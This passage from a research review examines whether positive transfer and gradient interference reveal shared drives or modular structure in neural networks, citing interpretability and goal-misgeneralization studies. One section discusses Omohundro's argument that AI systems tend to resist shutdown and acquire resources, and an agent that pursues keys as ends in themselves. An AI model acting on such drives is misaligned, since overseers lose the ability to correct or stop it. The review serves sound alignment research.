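That graded arrangement is puzzling, however. In the papers' equations, task A's plants feed into only one module and task B's plants into only the other. Activity on the two tasks should then vary in different units, and so at right angles, whatever the rules are. According to the papers, the hidden states were sorted by the "feature" of each stimulus, but the papers also use that word for the season, so the angles may not compare the two tasks alone. The same equations imply that learning B leaves every weight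 that A uses unchanged, which would make the modular network's low interference a consequence of its design. The single network's behaviour is therefore more informative.

Both papers acknowledge that changing the starting weights also affects how training proceeds, so the number of directions may not be what matters. They share most of their authors and describe the same experiment, so they are not independent replications.

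### Interference and room to separate

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did measure gradients, and it also linked strong interference with a lack of separate resources. It analysed networks that learn many regression tasks through a shared layer of limited width. Each task needs its own features, which are orthogonal to those of the other tasks. The best shared layer of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is a feature's strength multiplied by how often its task appears.

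Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one makes up 8%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's four strongest features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08. The best use of a layer of width 3 is therefore to represent only the common task's features, while a layer of width 4 also has room for the rare task's strongest feature.

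In the narrow networks, an example of the rare task left a trace that further training on the common tasks soon erased. Wide networks kept it and built on it. Huang and colleagues prove that the length of the common tasks' gradient is at most

$$2\sqrt{\mu\,\delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and $\delta$ is the part of those tasks that the network has not yet captured. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, their gradients are weak and no longer disturb the rare one. Language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights behaved similarly. The larger ones learned more of the rare tasks, represented more of the tasks' features and had less gradient interference.

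In these networks, interference was stronger when the rare task lacked secure capacity of its own and weaker when the network had enough capacity for both tasks. Someone who took interference as evidence of separate parts would therefore have ranked the networks in the wrong order.

### Which pairings researchers have observed

The studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found:

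| Network | Measure of interference | Measure of structure | What occurred together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with four skills | Lost scores, and gradients in a separate run | Changed and active neurons, reversal of weights | Large loss, near-zero cosine, many shared active neurons |
| Bilingual models from 2020 | Scores and gradients | Weights each language needs | Early conflict, many shared weights, some specific ones |
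| Recent multilingual models | No gradient comparison | Replacing or removing components | Shared heads, a shared core and language-specific weights |
| Small single network, tasks in turn | Behaviour | Directions of hidden activity | Most interference where the tasks stayed entangled |
| Networks of different widths | Gradients and forgetting | Features present in the network | Less interference where more tasks had features |

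The divided-network view most needs evidence that gradients conflict persistently on particular weights and that those same weights then divide into parts that ablation shows serve different tasks. That evidence is missing. The bilingual models come closest, but their conflict was strongest early on, and nobody traced it to the weights that became specific to one language.

There is also no example of the opposite combination, in which gradient conflict persists in a large network whose tasks have been shown to share a computation. The four-skill model had strong interference and heavily shared activity, but there was no measurable conflict in its full gradient and no proof of a shared computation. There is better causal evidence of sharing in the multilingual models, but no record of their gradients.

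One could fill part of this gap with the BLOOM checkpoints by computing the gradients for pairs of languages on the heads that carry out agreement, at the same eight points in training. This would show whether the gradients conflicted before sharing grew, while it grew or not at all.

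## Whether positive transfer shows shared drives

Positive transfer, in which training an agent on one goal improves its performance on another, can have many causes. One is a shared drive, a disposition to seek the same intermediate condition under many different final goals. For example, the agent might have learned to gather resources whatever it is trying to do. Several of the other causes also operate in networks that have no goals.

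### Why training might create shared drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The paper calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off. It also tries to get more space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal.

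That argument concerns what a capable system would work out for itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds a claim about training. It assumes that agents are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. An accidental feature of one task correlates with reward only on that task, so training on a wide range of tasks should eliminate many goals based on such features. But many real tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce seeking them, until the agent seeks them for their own sake.

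The two arguments are about different agents. Omohundro's chess robot seeks resources because it has calculated that they serve its current goal, and it would stop if they no longer did. Its goals have only the planner in common. The other agent has a drive to seek resources that doesn't depend on any calculation, so it might keep seeking them after they stopped being useful.

If a drive to gather resources helps with both tasks A and B, an agent that acquired it on A should learn B faster. Inferring a shared drive from positive transfer reverses this reasoning. That inference would be reliable only if little else could make learning one task help with another.

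### Pixels, random labels and nonsense

An image classifier takes no actions and seeks nothing, so a drive cannot explain why learning one set of images helps it learn another. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs, clip art, quick drawings or chest X-rays. The usual explanation for the benefit is that the network reuses features, such as detectors for edges and shapes. To disrupt those features, the researchers cut the new images into blocks and shuffled the blocks. At the extreme, they shuffled single pixels, which destroys every shape and leaves only the collection of pixel values.

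As the blocks got smaller, the pretrained network lost much of its accuracy advantage on photographs and clip art, so features did matter for accuracy on those images. But it kept learning at roughly the same speed, while networks with random starting weights slowed drastically. The pretrained weights evidently suited the pixel values, regardless of what the pictures showed.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 small photographs with random labels, which made the first task meaningless, and then trained it on 25,000 different photographs. With some settings, it learned the new labels faster than a fresh network did, even when those labels were also random. They had scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, so larger weights could not explain the gain.

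Their explanation relies on symmetry. The initial weights of the first layer have no preferred direction, and random labels add none, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the images. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the weights end up varying along the same principal directions as the data. This gives the next task a better starting point. But with a different initial scale and number of random classes, training on random labels slowed later learning because the later layers had specialized too much.

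Language models can benefit from meaningless data. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, pretrained a small model on documents made of random three-letter "words". The model had to perform simple operations on them, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contained a keyword. They then trained it to summarize real texts. On news articles and basketball statistics, this pretraining gave on average 95% of the improvement that ordinary pretraining gives over starting from random weights. On two benchmarks with shorter summaries, it gave 37%.

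Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from better starting weights rather than knowledge, but their results suggest that the model also learns a skill, copying text. When they changed one pretraining task so that the model no longer had to copy text, its later score on news articles dropped from 34.50 to 10.15. A model that started with random weights scored 9.86. A different kind of network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.68 without pretraining and gained almost nothing from pretraining on nonsense text.

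Newer work further supports the idea that such data teach skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generate training data with simple algorithms that sort lists, remove duplicates or balance brackets. After training on bracket sequences, a small network learned to retrieve an item from a long list with 98% accuracy, compared with 10% without that training. In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, adding 0.1% to 0.3% of such data improved later training on English text, code and mathematics. To reach the same loss, models that started this way needed 55% of the usual English data, 67% of the code and 86% of the mathematics.

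Two controls count against the simpler explanation that the benefit came from better-scaled weights. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the benefit, even though the mix of symbols stayed the same. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy. In the larger models, the useful structure was mainly in the attention layers for code and in the feedforward layers for English.

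In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on data from simulated grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Starting with 164 million tokens of these data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary language.

### Shared skills and answer formats

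Reasoning tasks can share skills that show up in what a model writes. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle and then tested it on very hard mathematics problems. The model had learned some mathematics earlier, but this stage of training contained none. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

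| Training on puzzles | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Imitating a stronger model's solutions | 23% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% |
| The same, with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

To find out what had carried over, they trained a classifier to sort the model's written reasoning into nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking and backtracking. On the mathematics problems, the original model made an average of 0.1 checks per solution. This rose to 4.0 after it imitated puzzle solutions and 5.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning also doubled the length of unbroken runs of computing and checking, but it cut backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of the backtracking. The evidence is mainly correlational, but it offers a plausible account of what the two domains share.

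A habit of checking results is a way of working, and its presence in two domains does not show that the model would keep checking when checking had no benefit. One could call the habit a shared drive because a verified result is useful in almost any problem, but that would be a very loose use of the term.

Skills can also explain why transfer is often one-sided. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 30% accuracy on puzzles after reinforcement learning on puzzles, while training on other domains improved its puzzle accuracy little or not at all. The paper suggests that the model had seen too few puzzles in pretraining to solve them without specific practice. A drive shared by both tasks would more naturally help in both directions, although one task might strengthen it more than the other.

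Some apparent transfer is a change in the format of the answers rather than their quality. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Many scoring programs look for a final answer inside a box, the standard format for mathematics problems. When asked to calculate a runner's speed, one model gave the correct option in a sentence before training and in a box afterwards. A program that reads only boxes counted the second answer but not the first.

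Lyu took four such before-and-after pairs with 7 billion weights and scored the same outputs twice. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the existing programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that recognizes an answer in either form found a gain of 4.0 points. The share of the reported gain that came from format was therefore

$$\frac{22.5 - 4.0}{22.5} \approx 82\% .$$

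When other language models read the answers instead, the estimate was 77%. The figure depends heavily on the scoring program and the model. It was 56% with a program that also looks for letters in the text, and only about 2% for a pair of models with 32 billion weights, partly because the original model already used boxes when asked.

Format matters within mathematics as well. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes training that rewarded the format and length of a solution but not its correctness. Llama and Mistral models trained this way scored 92% to 97% as high as those rewarded for correct answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. Much of what such training brings out in a model may therefore have little to do with the particular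 task.

### A common model of the environment

Agents that pursue different goals in the same environment can share knowledge of how that environment works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes PlaNet, an agent that chooses its actions using three learned models. One estimates the current state from the agent's observations and past actions, another predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the third predicts the reward in a given state. PlaNet compares possible plans by predicting the states they would lead to and adding up the rewards. If an agent of this kind has several goals, its score for a plan of $H$ steps under goal $k$ is

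$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r_k(\hat s_t),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state after step $t$ and $\hat r_k$ the predicted reward under that goal.

Each goal has its own reward model $\hat r_k$, but all goals share the model that predicts states. Suppose the agent first learns to find cheese in a maze and then learns to find coins. Its knowledge of the walls and corridors helps it plan routes to the coins, which is positive transfer. The two reward models may still have nothing in common, and the agent does not have to seek any intermediate condition for its own sake.

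The paper also notes that a better model of the environment can make outcomes worse if the reward model is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Transfer measures skill, which can improve while the goal remains wrong.

A shared world model is hardest to rule out as the cause of positive transfer in general agents, the agents for which the idea of shared drives matters most. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that generalizes across multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment. Whenever such an agent transfers well from one goal to another in the same environment, that model is an obvious possible cause.

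### Mathematics training and science scores

Transfer can occur even when two tasks change a network's weights in nearly unrelated directions. Zhu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its accuracy on science questions rose from 34.9% to 42.5%. Training on science itself raised it to 48.5%, so the gain from mathematics was more than half as large as the gain from science. Yet the cosines between the weight changes for different tasks averaged about 0.00001, no larger than expected by chance in a network that size.

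Supervised fine-tuning gave almost the reverse result. The cosines between the tasks' weight changes were far larger, roughly 0.1 to 1 in magnitude, and some were negative. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered science accuracy to 28.0%.

So positive transfer can occur without aligned updates. But the cosines compare the total changes over whole training runs, and gradients at a single step may still contain useful information. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradient geometry to estimate which domains will help others, and choosing training data this way beat random choice in all six domains tested.

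A near-zero cosine also leaves room for a small common part. Suppose that two weight changes both contain the same vector, and that each adds an unrelated remainder 300 times as long. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 300^2} \approx 0.00001 .$$

If the loss is steep in the common direction, that small part could account for much of the transfer, just as a small part of the parameter change caused most of the forgetting in the earlier example.

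It is unclear why mathematics training improved science scores. The science test used multiple-choice questions from six subjects, including astronomy and college chemistry, so answer format may account for some of the gain. Lyu found large format effects on questions from the same benchmark, though in other models.

A further experiment makes the benefit look less robust. Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on mathematics, science, logic and code, then added all four weight changes to the original. The combined model scored 48.0% on science. Leaving out the mathematics change lowered this only to 47.8%, while leaving out the science change lowered it to 37.5%. The other three changes together therefore gave science less of a boost than mathematics training had given on its own. (These copies trained all their weights, whereas the earlier ones trained a small set of added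 weights, which may explain part of the difference.)

These results do not concern drives. The model answered one question at a time, with no resources to gather and no threat to its continued operation, so it had no intermediate goal to pursue.

### Keys that open nothing

Evidence of a drive looks quite different. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the key-collecting agent mentioned earlier, in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. If the agent collects $k$ keys in a maze with $C$ chests, it can open at most

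$$\min(k, C)$$

of them. During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth a chest. An agent that wanted keys would have done about as well as one that wanted chests.

The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying, and it spent the rest of the episode on them while chests remained unopened.

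Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests sometimes. They suggest that keys were an easier target to learn because they gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than chests.

The informative step was to make the extra keys useless. As long as an intermediate condition is useful, any competent agent will seek it, whatever its reasons. Consider three agents that have all learned to collect keys under several goals:

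| Agent | Keys useful | Keys useless, familiar goal | Keys useless, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans afresh for each goal | Collects | Stops | Does not collect |
| Has a shared drive towards keys | Collects | Continues | Collects |
| Has a separate habit for each goal | Collects | Continues | No reason to collect |

Transfer and ordinary performance are both measured when keys are useful, and the agents behave alike in that case. Making the keys useless reveals which agent is the planner. Distinguishing a shared drive from a set of habits requires also testing the agent with a new goal, or intervening on its representation of its goal.

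Collecting the extra keys must also delay the reward, because an agent whose only goal was chests might still pick up keys that lay directly on its route. In the experiment, the extra keys required detours. If a reward loses 1% of its value with every step of delay, a 20-step detour reduces it by about 18%.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this requirement explicit for a new version of the game. It compares the true goal of collecting chests with a second goal that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour, because an agent that pursues keys soon runs out of them and turns to the chests. Only the mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests can reveal which goal an agent has learned, because in most of them an agent that pursues keys makes long detours to collect them.

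The original experiment is limited evidence for a shared drive. The agent had only one task, so the result shows a disposition towards a means, but not that this disposition serves many goals. Alternatively, the agent may have wanted chests and wrongly expected every key to be useful, since it had never seen more keys than chests. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments.

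They tested two such explanations in another game. During training, the agent had to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall, so they let it pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

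*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies two conditions under which even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead an agent badly away from its intended goal: the agent cannot often visit highly rewarding states, and it can often visit states that are useful as a means but produce little reward themselves. The test mazes were somewhat similar, with a few chests that each gave a reward once and many keys that gave none.

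### When transfer would be evidence

Transfer would be some evidence of a shared drive if two tasks had only an intermediate goal in common. How much it should change one's mind depends on how often transfer occurs without a drive:

$$\frac{P(\text{drive}\mid\text{transfer})}{P(\text{no drive}\mid\text{transfer})} = \frac{P(\text{drive})}{P(\text{no drive})}\times\frac{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{drive})}{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{no drive})} .$$

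Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a drive shared between two tasks, and that such a drive would produce positive transfer 90% of the time. If transfer also occurs 70% of the time without a shared drive, observing it raises the probability of one only to 12.5%. If the tasks have so little else in common that transfer would otherwise occur 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why inferring a shared drive from transfer requires an unusual pair of tasks that have little else in common.

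Such pairs are very hard to find. Training on random labels can speed up later learning, so even a first task with no useful pattern to learn may help by improving the weights. Tasks for the same agent usually have much more in common, including the kind of input, the form of the output and the way the environment responds.

Tasks that share an intermediate goal are also similar in other ways. If two games both require keys, the agent must recognize keys and find its way to them in both. It can reuse those abilities without any general desire for keys, and researchers can't remove those abilities from the comparison without also removing the shared goal.

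A better approach would be to hold the abilities constant. Suppose an agent is about to learn a game in which keys open doors. One copy first practises a game in which keys open chests. A second copy practises in the same mazes, but touching a key ends the game, so it has to recognize keys and steer around them. If both copies then learn the door game equally fast, recognition and navigation are enough to explain the benefit. If the first copy learns faster, a drive towards keys may have carried over, or the second copy's habit of avoiding keys may have slowed it down. A third copy that practised with harmless, useless keys would help separate these two explanations.

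The same comparison would be harder for resources such as money or computing time. Tasks that reward an agent for acquiring them also tend to require it to plan ahead, deal with other agents and keep track of what it has. A control task would have to require all those skills without making the resource worth seeking.

A shared drive can also cause negative transfer. An agent that has learned to collect keys will waste time in a new game where keys are useless, and it may do worse than an agent trained on that game alone. Someone who looked for drives only between tasks that help each other would miss this case, where the drive would be easiest to see.

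## Tests that can show whether a network is unified or divided

To find out whether two tasks share a computation, researchers have to intervene on the trained network. They can ablate the parts that one task needs and see whether performance on the other gets worse. They can also change an internal representation, such as an agent's current target, and see whether the rest of the network responds as it would to a real change. Both tests have weaknesses, some large enough to reverse the conclusion.

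### Attribution patching

The surest way to find the neurons a task needs is to alter them one at a time. In a large language model this would take more than a million runs for every example. Attribution patching, the method behind the neuron scores in Li and Li's study of a model's first 165 steps, estimates all the effects at once:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one place and need different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is".
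2. Run the model on both and record the activity $z_i$ of every neuron $i$ just before the answer.
3. Let $M$ be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and compute how fast $M$ changes with each neuron's activity.
4. Multiply this rate by the difference in activity, then add up the results over all the task's pairs of prompts.

For one pair, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i} .$$

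The gradient here is with respect to activity, not weights, so it is not the gradient used in training. A neuron with an activity of 2 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and a gradient of 0.3, scores (2 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron that responds to plurals but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

The method assumes that $M$ changes linearly with a neuron's activity, and its estimates can be badly wrong when the relationship is not linear. Suppose a neuron adds its activity to $M$, up to a maximum of 1, and its activity is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. Swapping the activities actually changes $M$ by 1, but the gradient at 3, where the curve is flat, gives an estimate of 0, and the gradient at 0 gives an estimate of 3. A refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two activities. With five points, at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the estimate is 1.2. Because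 these estimates can be wrong, researchers normally check high-scoring neurons by ablating them.

### Four domains in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to this question most broadly, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (such as making verbs agree with their subjects), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (such as judging whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as inferring what someone feels).

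For each task, the comparison used the top-scoring 0.1% of a model's feedforward neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons was 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains.

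They then ablated the top neurons of one task while the model performed another, replacing each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
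|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is strong evidence of modules in large language models, and all six models showed the pattern. But the averages make the pattern look somewhat clearer than it is. About two-thirds of the same-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, and if each domain had equal weight, the average loss would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

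Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many top neurons as expected by chance. But two tasks in the same domain, with an overlap of 12.9%, share only about 23% of their top neurons. When Han and colleagues widened the sets to the top 5% of neurons, the gap narrowed considerably, with overlaps of 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains.

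The size of the ablation effect also depends on the method. Activity taken from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, using average activity instead reduced the same-domain loss from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were then 1 point or less, so the effect was still selective.

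Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, and this alone might make them activate the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with several measures of how similar the prompts are in wording and meaning. None of these measures recovered the domains nearly as well as neuron overlap did, and tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the team controlled for this similarity. But the measures didn't compare the answers. The neuron scores came from the position just before the answer, so a neuron that helps produce numbers could matter for many arithmetic tasks without taking part in the arithmetic.

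They also ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that fails most of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the other tasks, but it didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They conclude that the modules depend on the model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is a weak control because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning prompt, which leaves little for attribution patching to detect, however the model is organized.

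Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because a model needs to keep different computations from interfering, both while it processes a text and while it learns. The part about learning restates the divided-network view. This remains a suggestion, because they studied finished models and measured no gradients between tasks. *PiKE*, meanwhile, found that gradient conflict was rare in language-model pretraining.

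Together, the two findings suggest that modules can form with little visible conflict. But they come from different models, and *PiKE* compared languages and text sources rather than cognitive domains. A page from a book can require grammar, arithmetic and an understanding of people, so conflict between those skills could cancel out within each source.

### Shared components, separate neurons

The same network can look unified or divided depending on the size of the parts one compares. Suppose two tasks each use 50 neurons in every feedforward block of a model, with no neurons in common. If one compares whole blocks, the tasks have identical circuits and a Jaccard overlap of 1, but if one compares individual neurons, the overlap is 0.

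*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows how much this matters in practice. It compared six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models of roughly 3 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it took the top-scoring 10% of units, and it defined the task's circuit as the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. It did this once for whole components (attention heads and feedforward blocks) and once for single neurons. These are the results with the refined version of attribution patching:

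| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap between two tasks' circuits | 0.56 on average | At most 0.19, apart from the two science tasks |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so the models looked unified at the level of components. They looked divided at the level of neurons, except on an easy and a hard set of questions from the same science exams, which had a neuron overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

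Neither description is clearly right. A shared component may do nothing specific to either task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The neuron circuits are specific, but they leave out most of what the model does on any given example, because only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example recur often enough to count as part of the task's circuit. Analyzing directions in the neurons' joint activity, rather than individual neurons, can change the answer again, as it did in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks.

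Measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared its main method with one that uses different rules to trace influence through the network. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The main method's circuits for two different tasks had a higher component overlap than that. An overlap of 12.9% in one study therefore can't be compared directly with an overlap of 0.19 in another.

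### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit can also explain a model's behaviour well without being a single mechanism. The usual measure of a circuit's quality is its faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct answer. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

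Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuit discovery on a dataset that mixed two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, each task's circuit failed on the other task, with a faithfulness of 0.12 or lower. Yet a circuit found from an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both tasks' circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. Someone who knew only the mixed circuit's faithfulness could have taken it for a unified mechanism.

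They also looked for the reverse problem, divisions within what people call one task. They varied a task's wording, complexity or subject matter and located a circuit for each version separately. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

A claim that two tasks have separate circuits needs a baseline from within one task, as claims about gradient conflict do. One such baseline is how much the circuits for two versions of the same task differ.

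### The same head in different tasks

Two tasks may use the same component for different jobs. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this with prompts that stated three facts about a small network of points, each about whether a particular link was present. The prompts differed only in whether the question was about fact 1 or fact 2.

One test measured how far an attention head's output moved when one fact changed from absent to present, divided by the total for all three facts. A second test edited the model's activity in an early layer. When a prompt asked about fact 1, the edit added the average difference in activity between prompts about fact 2 and prompts about fact 1. The written question did not change, but the two edited models switched to the other question's answer in all 512 cases where the answers differed. Random edits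 of the same layer never changed an answer.

The same later heads now responded to a different fact. In Gemma-2-9B, fact 2's share of the response rose by 78.9 percentage points in one head and 97.1 in another. The heads' effects on later parts of the model also moved most of the way towards the pattern normally seen with the other question. But no single head controlled the switch. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either of the two to its original output, they undid less than 2% of the change in the model's preference.

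Whether these heads do the same job in both tasks depends partly on how the job is described. They carry information about fact 1 in one task and fact 2 in the other, which could be called two jobs, or the single job of carrying information about whichever fact the question requires. Under the second description, they are shared machinery that the task redirects, much like the toy network in which a task cue multiplies a single weight. A list of active heads would be the same under either description.

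In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For a given task, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. One head produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and words like "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

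They also went beyond measuring overlap by copying the heads' activity into a prompt that contained no description of the task. Activity from an instruction and activity from examples both raised accuracy on the intended task, with about the same effect. Activity from a related task, copied into the same heads, did not raise it. So although both comparisons involved shared heads, the heads played interchangeable roles across styles of prompt but not across tasks.

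### Changing an agent's target or plan

The most useful intervention on an agent is to change an internal goal and see whether the agent competently pursues the new one. The useless keys in Langosco and colleagues' mazes tested what an agent seeks. Changing an internal goal tests how the agent reaches what it seeks, and whether the same mechanism can guide it to a different goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early example, examined a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was.

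About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activity laid out like the maze. To test them, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, though not only, through the cheese's position.

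Setting a single activity value, out of 32,768 at that stage, was often enough to send the network to a chosen place. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself also redirected the network more reliably than editing all eleven channels. Mini and colleagues conclude that they had not found all the circuits that track the cheese.

This network was trained on one goal, so the experiment cannot show that several goals share a planner. It does show that a mechanism can be redirected without being goal-general, because a mechanism used only for cheese can accept many different cheese positions.

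Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, intervened on plans instead of targets. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle that involves pushing four boxes onto four target squares, where a box can easily get permanently stuck. The agent is a recurrent network with no built-in model of the game. For each square, a linear classifier could predict from the agent's activity whether the agent would step there again, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

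To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activity to mark the short route as unused and to set the direction for one square on the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates when they edited each of the agent's three layers:

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random edit | Route of a box | Same, random edit |
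|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit specified only one step of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. This is better evidence of planning than an edit specifying the whole route would have been. The random edits are a noisy baseline because their success rates varied widely between vectors.

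Training records supported the same interpretation. Over the first 50 million steps, the agent began to benefit from extra time to think at about the stage when the classifiers could decode its plans well. A planner can evidently form in ordinary training, but every Sokoban level has the same goal, so this result doesn't show whether several goals would share a planner or whether conflict between the goals would affect that sharing.

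### An experiment that varies the conflict

A decisive experiment would have to change the amount of conflict while keeping the goals, the data and the architecture the same. For example, agents could learn to reach six kinds of object in mazes, with a cue showing the current goal. All six goals would use one shared network, and a small output layer for each goal would turn the shared activity into a move. Two other kinds of object would appear in the mazes but never be goals.

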